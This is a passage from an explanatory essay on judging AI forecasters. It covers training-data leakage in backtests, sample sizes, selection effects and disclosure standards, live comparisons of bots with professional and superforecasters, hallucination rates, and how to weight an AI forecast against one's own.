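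Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a similar problem with forecasting questions. Nine models scored much better on questions that had settled before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling the models to use only what was known before January 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned events after that date, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. The remaining gap may overstate the leakage, because the earlier questions were also closer to January 2023 and would probably have been easier even for a model that followed the instruction perfectly.

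### Measuring leakage and correcting for it

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't establish whether leakage occurred. The study tested five leading models only on questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models legitimately have more information about the world just before their cutoff than about the world a year later, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

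Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The error shrinks to $(1-w)$ of its original size, and because the Brier score squares the error, the share of the score that disappears is:

$$1-(1-w)^2$$

A 40% forecast made without leaked information gets a Brier score of 0.36 if the event happens. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

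Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions and the other's left them out. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The benefit was largest on the hardest questions.

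A tester can estimate leakage by comparing the model under test with a second model that could not have known any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, where lower is better, while the second model scores 0.17 and 0.19. The second model's change of 0.02 comes from differences in the questions and from ageing knowledge. Subtracting it from the tested model's change of 0.06 leaves 0.04 for leakage, so the tested model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.16. This works only if the two models' knowledge ages in the same way. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in one model when they compared it with a better matched model, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5.

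Another method is to look for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5, although only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, but their tests could have missed moderate leakage.

A company that publishes a backtest should label it as one and disclose how it chose the questions, how it restricted searches and when each model was released. The release date is safer to rely on than the stated training cutoff, because a model can't have been trained on events after its release. But the release date is unreliable too if the company later adds recent news to the model's standing instructions, which Paleka and colleagues say has happened with Anthropic's Claude.

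### Why a short record proves little

Live tests avoid most leakage, but they produce results slowly, so live records tend to be short. Luck affects the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores, even when both answer the same question. If one forecaster says $p$, the other says $b$ and the event's true chance is $q$, then, according to *Foresight Arena*, the standard deviation of the difference (its typical spread around the average) is:

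$$s = 2\,|b-p|\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Two forecasters who are 20 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance have a standard deviation of 0.2. A realistic advantage is much smaller than that, perhaps 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, a tester needs about this many questions:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.2}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100$$

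The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the test's power. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. *Foresight Arena* gives a figure of only about 1,400 questions for the same gap, because it assumes that forecasters differ by 15 points and tests only whether a given forecaster is better than the other, not also whether it is worse.

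The less accurate forecaster therefore often wins a short contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. When the events are close to 50–50, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and 2% after 400. MacKay won his own mathematics department's World Cup contest in 2010 by 0.002, over 64 matches. He estimates that a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

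Simulations of other contests give similar results. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points beats one with a typical error of 20 points about 75% of the time in a 100-question tournament. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) assumed that the winner of a real contest with 57 entrants had forecast exactly the true probabilities. Even then, the contest would have needed about 576 matches to give that person a 95% chance of winning.

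These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose two forecasters disagree about who will win a presidential election, and then answer twenty questions about tariffs, student loans and court appointments that depend on the winner. The election largely decides who does better on all twenty. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only:

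$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 3,100 questions come in groups of twenty, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 1,070 independent questions. If the correlation is 1, they provide as much as 155, one for each group.

An average score should therefore come with an interval that shows how much luck could have changed it, and the calculation should treat related questions as a group. Tao and colleagues go further and allow only one question per real-world event. Their 95% intervals showed that the gaps between three of the four main models they tested could easily have been due to chance.

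### The best of a large field

If 1,000 bots guess ten coin flips at random, about one of them will get all ten right, because the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,024. About eleven will get at least nine. Someone who sees only the best bot's results might think it could predict coin flips.

The same thing happens with real forecasters. Suppose 100 are equally good, and luck typically shifts each one's average Brier score by 0.01. The one with the best score will look about 0.025 better than it is, which is more than most real advantages. Similarly, if none of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had any skill, about nine would still pass a test that a bot without skill has a 5% chance of passing.

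Companies can create the same problem in private by trying 200 prompts on one backtest and publishing the best result. The published score then reflects luck as well as the quality of the prompt.

A ranking of many forecasters also favours those who gamble. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether later coins will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. An honest forecaster says 50% each time, while one rival always says 67% and another always says 33%. After enough flips, one of the rivals will almost certainly have the best log score and the honest forecaster will come second. But the honest forecaster has the best expected score, −0.69 per flip compared with −0.75 for either rival. Similarly, an AI system that treats one election result as certain could top a ranking for a year if it happens to be right.

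The simplest remedy is to test the forecaster again on new questions. A winner that was just lucky will usually fall back towards the average, especially if those questions depend on different major events. Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer one. Two of the top ten human forecasters from spring were in the top ten again, which would be unlikely in a large field if only luck mattered. So the spring ranking probably reflected both skill and luck.

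A company should disclose how many systems, prompts and accounts it tried, and name its main entry before the test begins. If it picked the winner afterwards, only results from after it made that choice are a fair test.

### Which questions count

Easy questions earn better Brier scores, so a record with many of them can hide a lack of skill on hard ones. Suppose a company's record covers 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about events with a 2% chance and 200 are close contests. A bot that assigns 2% to every question in the first group and 50% to every question in the second can expect an average score of about 0.066. That score looks excellent even though the bot has no skill at predicting the close contests, which are probably why people consult it.

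Repetition makes a record look longer than it is. A bot that forecasts one election every day for 100 days has made 100 forecasts, but they all depend on a single outcome. Tao and colleagues collected evidence at 614 points in time for 150 questions and averaged each question's results before calculating uncertainty intervals, so the extra forecasts don't count as extra questions. Near-repeats are harder to spot. Paleka and colleagues found that about half of an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. A good score on that set might be weak evidence that a forecaster understands business or elections.

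A track record can also mislead if the company leaves out some questions, such as those its system failed to answer, those it considers badly worded, or those that took too long to settle. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but a company that chooses what to exclude after seeing the outcomes can remove its worst misses. It should publish its rule for selecting questions before the test starts and account for every question that met the rule.

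A published track record should also include a reference forecast. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and a system with a search tool may find the market's price and repeat it. It will then score about as well as the market without adding anything. For this reason, Tao and colleagues hid search results that showed the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the system the price and measuring how much its forecast improves on it.

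### When the forecaster changes

AI companies often replace a model without changing the product's name. An advertised record may therefore belong mostly to a system that no longer exists. The new version is often better, so the old record can make it look worse than it is, but users can't assume it has improved.

An AI forecaster's accuracy depends on its search service as well as its model. When Tao and colleagues kept the same model and changed only the search service, the Brier score varied by up to 0.043. The four main models they tested differed by only 0.027 when they all used the same service. A company that kept its model but moved to a cheaper search service could make its forecasts noticeably worse without announcing a new version. A useful version history would list and date changes to the model, search tools, prompts and method of combining forecasts.

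Starting a new record after every change would leave most systems with almost no record. It is better to run the old and new versions on the same live questions for a while. Because the two versions will usually give similar forecasts, luck affects the difference between their scores less. If their forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the score difference on each question is at most 0.05, and about 200 independent questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.01 between their average scores. The company can then show the old record, the new record and the side-by-side comparison.

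### What a profit shows

Some companies offer profits instead of scores as evidence. In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander reports a startup founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. That is about 57,000 times the original stake, although Alexander later rounds it up to 100,000. He believes the claim but gives no account records.

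If the odds on every bet were fair, no betting strategy could have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because the average result would still be $35. That makes luck a poor explanation for an account that somebody chose to follow in advance. But people heard about this account because it won. If 57,000 people each started with $35 and kept betting everything until they reached $2 million or went broke, about one would succeed by luck.

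The list of bets would help show whether the profit came from luck or skill. A bettor who staked everything each time at even odds could pass $2 million with sixteen wins in a row, and a few people in a large crowd could do that by luck. A steady profit over thousands of smaller bets would be very hard to explain by luck. Alexander says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, which makes this second pattern plausible.

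Even a real profit is a poor measure of a system's forecasting skill, because profit also depends on the size of the bets. MacKay describes Kelly betting, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For someone who wins 60% of bets at even odds, the formula gives a stake of 20% of their money each time. Their money then grows by about 2% per bet, which is enough to turn $35 into $2 million after roughly 540 bets. Someone with the same forecasts who stakes 40% each time will slowly lose money.

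The size of the market also limits how far others can repeat a past profit. Near the end of that run of bets, the stakes would be close to $400,000, enough to move the price in a small market. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. A customer who bought access to the system today could not expect the same return.

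Other evidence suggests that such profits are unusual for general-purpose models. *Foresight Arena* cites a test in which six leading AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on the rival exchange Polymarket averaged about 1%. Tao and colleagues simulated bets whenever a model disagreed with the market by more than 5 points. After accounting for fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, no model made a significant profit. The founder's claim could still be true, because a specialized system may be better at choosing markets.

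To assess the claim, an outsider would need Kalshi statements for every account the founder controlled, including any that lost money. These would have to show deposits and withdrawals, since later deposits would make the growth from $35 meaningless. The outsider would also need the costs of computing and trading, and the probability the AI gave before each bet, to score its forecasts separately from the profits. Journalists can do part of this. In The Currency's *why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, the Wall Street Journal used a bettor's account records to check that he had turned about $2,000 into $41,000, partly with a strategy he had developed with the help of AI. That confirms his winnings up to that point, but they were untypical, as the article's title indicates.

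### A specimen disclosure

The table shows what full disclosure could look like for an invented company. "Worse" and "better" compare the company's Brier score with that of the market price.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | All 1,240 raw probabilities, each with public proof of the time it was made |
| Question-selection rule | A random 5% of yes-or-no questions that opened on two named markets from March to August 2026 and were due to settle within 90 days |
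| Outcomes | 1,180 settled, 22 cancelled, 38 still open |
| Brier score | 0.171 |
| Reference forecast | Market price at the same moment, which scored 0.165 |
| Difference | 0.006 worse (95% interval: 0.005 better to 0.017 worse), with related questions grouped together |
| Results by domain | Politics 0.014 worse (310 questions), economics 0.010 worse (420), sport 0.003 better (450) |
| Results by horizon | Under a week 0.001 worse (500 questions), one to four weeks 0.006 worse (400), longer 0.015 worse (280) |
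| Version history | Version 3.1 until 14 June, 0.009 worse (640 questions); version 3.2, with a new model and search service, 0.003 worse (540) |
| Other entries | Three other bots, with full results; the company named this one as its main entry in February |
| Who paid | The company paid for the test and for the outside auditor who checked the records |

An advertisement could truthfully say that this system had a Brier score of 0.171 over more than a thousand live forecasts. The full disclosure shows that the market price, which is available for free, was probably at least as good, especially for questions more than four weeks ahead. It also lets others recalculate the results with a different score.

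A company can prove when it made its forecasts without revealing them early. On *Foresight Arena*, a forecaster first publishes a code calculated from the forecasts and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but changing even one forecast would produce a different code. After the deadline, the forecaster publishes the forecasts and the random number, and anyone can check that they match the code.

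A disclosure also has to say whether the forecasts were real or simulated. *Foresight Arena* includes a table that ranks agents with names such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2" by Brier score, to four decimal places. The scores come from a simulation, and the names are placeholders for models that had not yet taken part. The paper explains this clearly, but someone who saw only the table could easily mistake it for a track record.

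### Precedents in weather forecasting and investment advertising

Weather forecasters learned early that a forecaster's score needs to be compared with that of a reference forecast. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that about 97% of his tornado forecasts were correct. Critics pointed out that he would have been right about 98% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. The skill score, which makes this kind of comparison, comes from weather forecasting, where the reference is often the usual weather for the time of year.

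The World Meteorological Organization sets standard procedures for checking forecasts. Major forecasting centres calculate the same scores for the same regions and the same number of days ahead, so no centre can report only its best results. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts upgrades its model, it runs the new version alongside the old one before switching, and also tests it on past dates. This backtest is less likely to mislead with a traditional weather model, which calculates the weather from physical equations and old observations, than with a language model, whose training data may include reports of what happened. Weather centres also get new outcomes from thousands of places every day, while an election forecaster may wait years for a few dozen.

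Investment advertising is a closer match for AI companies, because the advertiser has an obvious reason to choose flattering numbers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its current marketing rule for investment advisers in 2020. Several of its requirements deal with the same problems:

- **Backtests:** The rule treats them as hypothetical performance. Advisers who use them must explain the assumptions and risks, and must have procedures to make sure the results are relevant to the intended audience.
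- **Fees:** An adviser who shows returns before fees must show returns after fees at least as prominently.
- **Selection:** Advisers generally have to show results for one, five and ten years. They can't leave out similar portfolios if doing so would make the results look materially better.
- **Inherited records:** An adviser can advertise results from a previous firm only if the people mainly responsible for them still manage the money and the accounts are similar enough.

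The rule on inherited records would be easy to apply to AI. A company could advertise an old version's results only if it still used the parts that mainly produced them.

In 2023 the commission charged the adviser Titan Global Capital Management with violating the rule. Titan had advertised an "annualized" return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy, based on the strategy's first three weeks. But the rule applies to investment advisers, so a company that sells election forecasts would not normally have to follow it.

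### What disclosure costs and how companies can game it

Full disclosure takes work. Tao and colleagues stored about 131,000 search results to document 150 questions. A small developer may not be able to afford such detailed records or an auditor. Live results also take time, and a developer may replace a system before it has answered enough questions.

Some forecasts are valuable only while they are secret. A trading firm that published its probabilities would help its competitors, and a manufacturer may not want anyone to know that it asked about a supplier's bankruptcy. Delaying publication would help the trading firm more than the manufacturer. For confidential questions, an outside auditor could check the forecasts and publish only the overall results, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

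A dishonest company could satisfy most of these requirements and still mislead people. Proof of timing shows that a forecast existed before the outcome, but it doesn't show how many other forecasts the company made. *Foresight Arena* lets anyone register an agent, so one person could enter fifty under different names and advertise the best. An organizer could make this harder by checking who owns each agent or charging an entry fee, although a fee would also discourage honest hobbyists.

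Breaking results down by category gives a company more chances to pick out a flattering one. If a company with no advantage over the market reports twenty independent categories, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test by luck. The company can then call itself the leading forecaster in that category, such as European by-elections. Naming the main categories in advance helps, as does requiring stronger evidence when many categories are reported.

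A company could also choose a rule for selecting questions that favors its system, such as including only markets where copying the price works well. It could rename a version to hide its poor record. An independent tester who chooses the questions and keeps every version on the list would prevent both, but the tester would need funding.

Buyers can make the problem worse by the way they set bonuses. MacKay points out that a bonus encourages honest forecasts only if it rises in proportion to the improvement in the forecaster's score. If a buyer instead pays a fixed bonus for a Brier score below 0.15, a company whose system is at 0.16 with a few questions left has a reason to replace its honest probabilities with 0% and 100%.

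## What live tests show about AI forecasters and advisors

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that settle within a few months. How close they are is still disputed, partly because earlier claims of parity didn't hold up. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). But that was a backtest, and the system beat the crowd only after its forecasts, but not the crowd's, were statistically adjusted. Its unadjusted score was 0.0999. Live tests are harder, and human professionals were ahead in all of the main ones until 2026.

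### Bots against professionals

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the 99 questions both teams answered in spring 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the tournament's other questions, so no bot could get onto the team through lucky guesses on these 99.

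For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professional team's probability}}\right)$$

A negative score means the professionals did better. If they gave what happened an 80% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means the bots gave it 79%.

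| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its interval is a calculation from the p-value that Wilson reports.

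The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap within a year. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large change, since the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. Better language models probably account for some of it. The bot makers who did best in Metaculus' spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. The software around the models improved too. At least one of Metaculus' own simple bots had finished in the top ten in every earlier season, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th.

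Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than any bot. Wilson reports that in summer, four professionals outscored every bot and six finished in the top ten. The summer tournament had 274 bots, so if everyone had been equally skilled, a lucky bot would probably have come first. That makes the four professionals' lead more impressive. However, a ranking by total score penalizes bots that miss questions. One spring bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had an average score that would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th.

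A person who buys access to one bot should therefore expect somewhat worse results than the team's. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. That is different from a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. A test with few questions will often miss a real difference.

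In Q4 2024, for example, the bots were 8.9 points behind, but the confidence interval just included zero, so that gap wasn't statistically significant either. This didn't show that the bots had caught up, and they lost clearly in the next two seasons.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a tester has to decide how big a gap would matter and then check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. If only a gap of more than 5 points matters, the spring result passes, because its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. If a gap of 3 points matters, it fails, because the professionals could still be almost 5 points ahead. The summer result fails at both thresholds. Its average is closer to zero than the spring average, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. Narrowing the summer interval to 2 points either side of its average would take about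 ten times as many questions.

Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots seemed stronger on numerical questions (3.47 points ahead) than on yes-or-no questions (2.51 behind) or multiple-choice questions (5.02 behind), although only nine questions were multiple-choice.

### The parity report and its critics

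The other main live test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these comparisons found a significant difference, so they have the same weakness as the summer FutureEval result. The Institute said that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that they could change as more questions settled.

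Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October, superforecasters had a Brier Index of 68.9 and the best AI systems had 68.8. Both scores are well above the 50 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but far below a perfect 100.

The superforecasters' score dates from July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helps, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do today. Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers when working for the company. It cites a randomized trial in which teams outperformed individuals. If that is right, the benchmark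 underestimates what superforecasters can do at their best, although few people who consult an AI could afford a team of superforecasters.

The choice of questions also matters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics, where a computer's ability to look up and process figures is a big advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the other half, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a better test of human-like judgment. Cassi's system was the first AI system to score higher than the superforecasters on that half as well. But Good Judgment notes that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are also largely about data.

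In an early 2026 survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected an AI to pass the benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Some superforecasters thought passing wouldn't mean much. One pointed out that if enough systems take the test, some system will eventually pass by chance. This is a more serious problem for ForecastBench than for FutureEval, where Metaculus chose the bot team using other questions.

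The obvious remedy is to have superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which participants update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

Observers disagree about whether AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind and now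 works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he compares the Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as people.

### Could the entrants have just copied the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An entrant can get a respectable score just by copying that price.

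In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. The count of 442 uses the price on the due date, although these figures have often been summarized as a comparison with the older price that entrants saw. The due-date price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older price. An AI system with a search tool might have found the newer price, but one that relied on the prompt could not.

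Dominus also estimated that an entrant who submitted the older price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. This comparison is fairer to the entrants but doesn't allow for luck. Either way, most entrants would have done at least as well by copying the market price.

The superforecasters and Cassi's system did better, scoring 4.67 and 5.67 points above the copying score on market questions. They also beat the newer price, by 0.0173 and 0.0220 on the Brier score. Each result would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.017 and p = 0.004), but neither is significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument holds up well for the superforecasters, who were the human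 benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for doing well on what were probably many of the same questions.

Ordinary language models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. According to Dominus, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. Even with the price, they would have scored higher by repeating it.

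It is harder to tell which entrants copied the market prices. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and one anonymous entrant's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market 67% of the time. But two good forecasters working separately would often agree, especially since half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

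The count of 442 shows that the market price is hard to beat. It doesn't show that AI forecasts are generally poor, because many of the 527 entries came from models that were never among the best. Someone who can look up the price on an active market should start from that and ask for evidence that an AI system improves on it. An AI forecaster may be more useful on the many questions that have no market, but its score on a test that supplied market prices is a poor guide to how well it will answer them.

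### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The comparison was a backtest, though the newspaper took steps to prevent leakage. The AI did neither better nor worse than the market, as Harford also reports.

Good Judgment describes why, citing the system's own account of one forecast, according to which it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Financial Times concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

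Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is a rate cut in September 2025. The superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, the market gave it a little over 90%, and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. Without a longer record, nobody can tell whether their certainty was justified or lucky. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test can't have covered more than about 14.

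### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that trained people already forecast events such as elections nearly as well as irreducible uncertainty allows. If so, AI systems can catch up with them but can't get far ahead. The results so far fit this prediction. The bot team improved by almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, then by only 1 point in summer. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the bots are still improving and have only just caught up.

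A steady lead for the bots would count against the argument. In FutureEval, that would mean several seasons of scores with intervals entirely above zero. But the tournament can't detect a small lead. The bots would have needed to be about 4 points ahead in spring, or 6 in summer, to reach statistical significance. A lead of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably say it was too small to matter.

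Two forecasters who have the same information and have both reached the limit must give the same probability. In spring the teams often differed. The spread of their scores implies that when the professionals gave 60% to what happened, the bots might typically have given it 50% or 72%. So at least one team had not reached the limit. It may have been close, because being 10 points from the true probability adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

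If an average of both teams' forecasts clearly outscored the professionals' own, the professionals must have had room to improve, even if they beat the bots. Consistent profits against prediction markets would be similar evidence, since market prices combine the forecasts of many people, including some experts. AI founders report trading profits, which would count as such evidence if someone confirmed them.

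The limit also depends on how much information a forecaster can use. De Neufville says that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could have done in the time. Professionals might be close to the limit for what a person can read in three days but well short of the limit for all public information. AI systems have room to improve too. De Neufville notes that they still can't read some web pages that people can.

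Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest case in which people were not near the limit. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen. But forecasters who miss in the same direction every year could correct for it, so some of their error is reducible. The argument that forecasters are near the limit may still hold for elections, where they have many past cases to learn from.

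### What this means for someone who asks a chatbot

The AI systems that match superforecasters are mostly specialized products, and an ordinary chatbot may be considerably worse. Harford gives ForecastBench scores of 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. So not every language model forecasts better than the average member of the public, although language models as a group have been reported to. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

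People who want advice also tend to ask conditional questions. Forecasters in a tournament might predict whether a company will cut jobs this year, but someone with a job offer from that company wants to know what will happen if they accept it. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. Good results in tournaments are therefore only indirect evidence that an AI gives good advice.

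Advice also depends on facts, and a chatbot may invent one when it doesn't know it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a wide range of subjects. Models can decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is a guessing rate:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

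The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses when it can't answer correctly and 0% for one that always declines to answer. Rates vary widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

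It would be a mistake to read 59% as the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong. The rate leaves out every question that a model gets right, and only one model did better than Astra on the share of questions answered correctly. Two invented models show how misleading the rate can be on its own:

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 |
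| Declined | 16 | 56 |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 30% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 71% | 45% |

Model B guesses half as often when it doesn't know, but Model A's answers are much more likely to be right. Anyone choosing between them needs to know both the guessing rate and the share of questions each answers correctly.

A low guessing rate isn't evidence of good forecasting either. Nobody knows the answer to a question about the future, so a forecaster that declined to answer whenever it didn't know would never make a forecast. It should give a probability, and AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether those probabilities are any good. The guessing rate is more relevant to the facts behind a forecast. If a chatbot tells a restaurant owner that 80% of second branches survive their first three years, and it made that figure up, its forecast for her second branch may be badly wrong even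 if the rest of its reasoning is sound. She can ask where the figure came from and check it before she signs a lease.

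## How much weight an AI forecast deserves

A restaurant owner who has checked the facts behind an AI's forecast still has to decide how far to move her own estimate toward it. Suppose she expects her second branch to take in $400,000 in its first year, and the AI forecasts $500,000. The best figure to plan around depends on how large her errors and the AI's usually are, and on whether they tend to make the same errors.

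### The best weights for two estimates

Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. The error variance of an unbiased estimate is its average squared error. Call hers $\sigma_1^2$ and the AI's $\sigma_2^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If she gives her own estimate a weight of $w$ and the AI's a weight of $1-w$, the combined estimate has an error variance of:

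$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The variance is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0$$

Solving for $w$ gives the best weight for her own estimate:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

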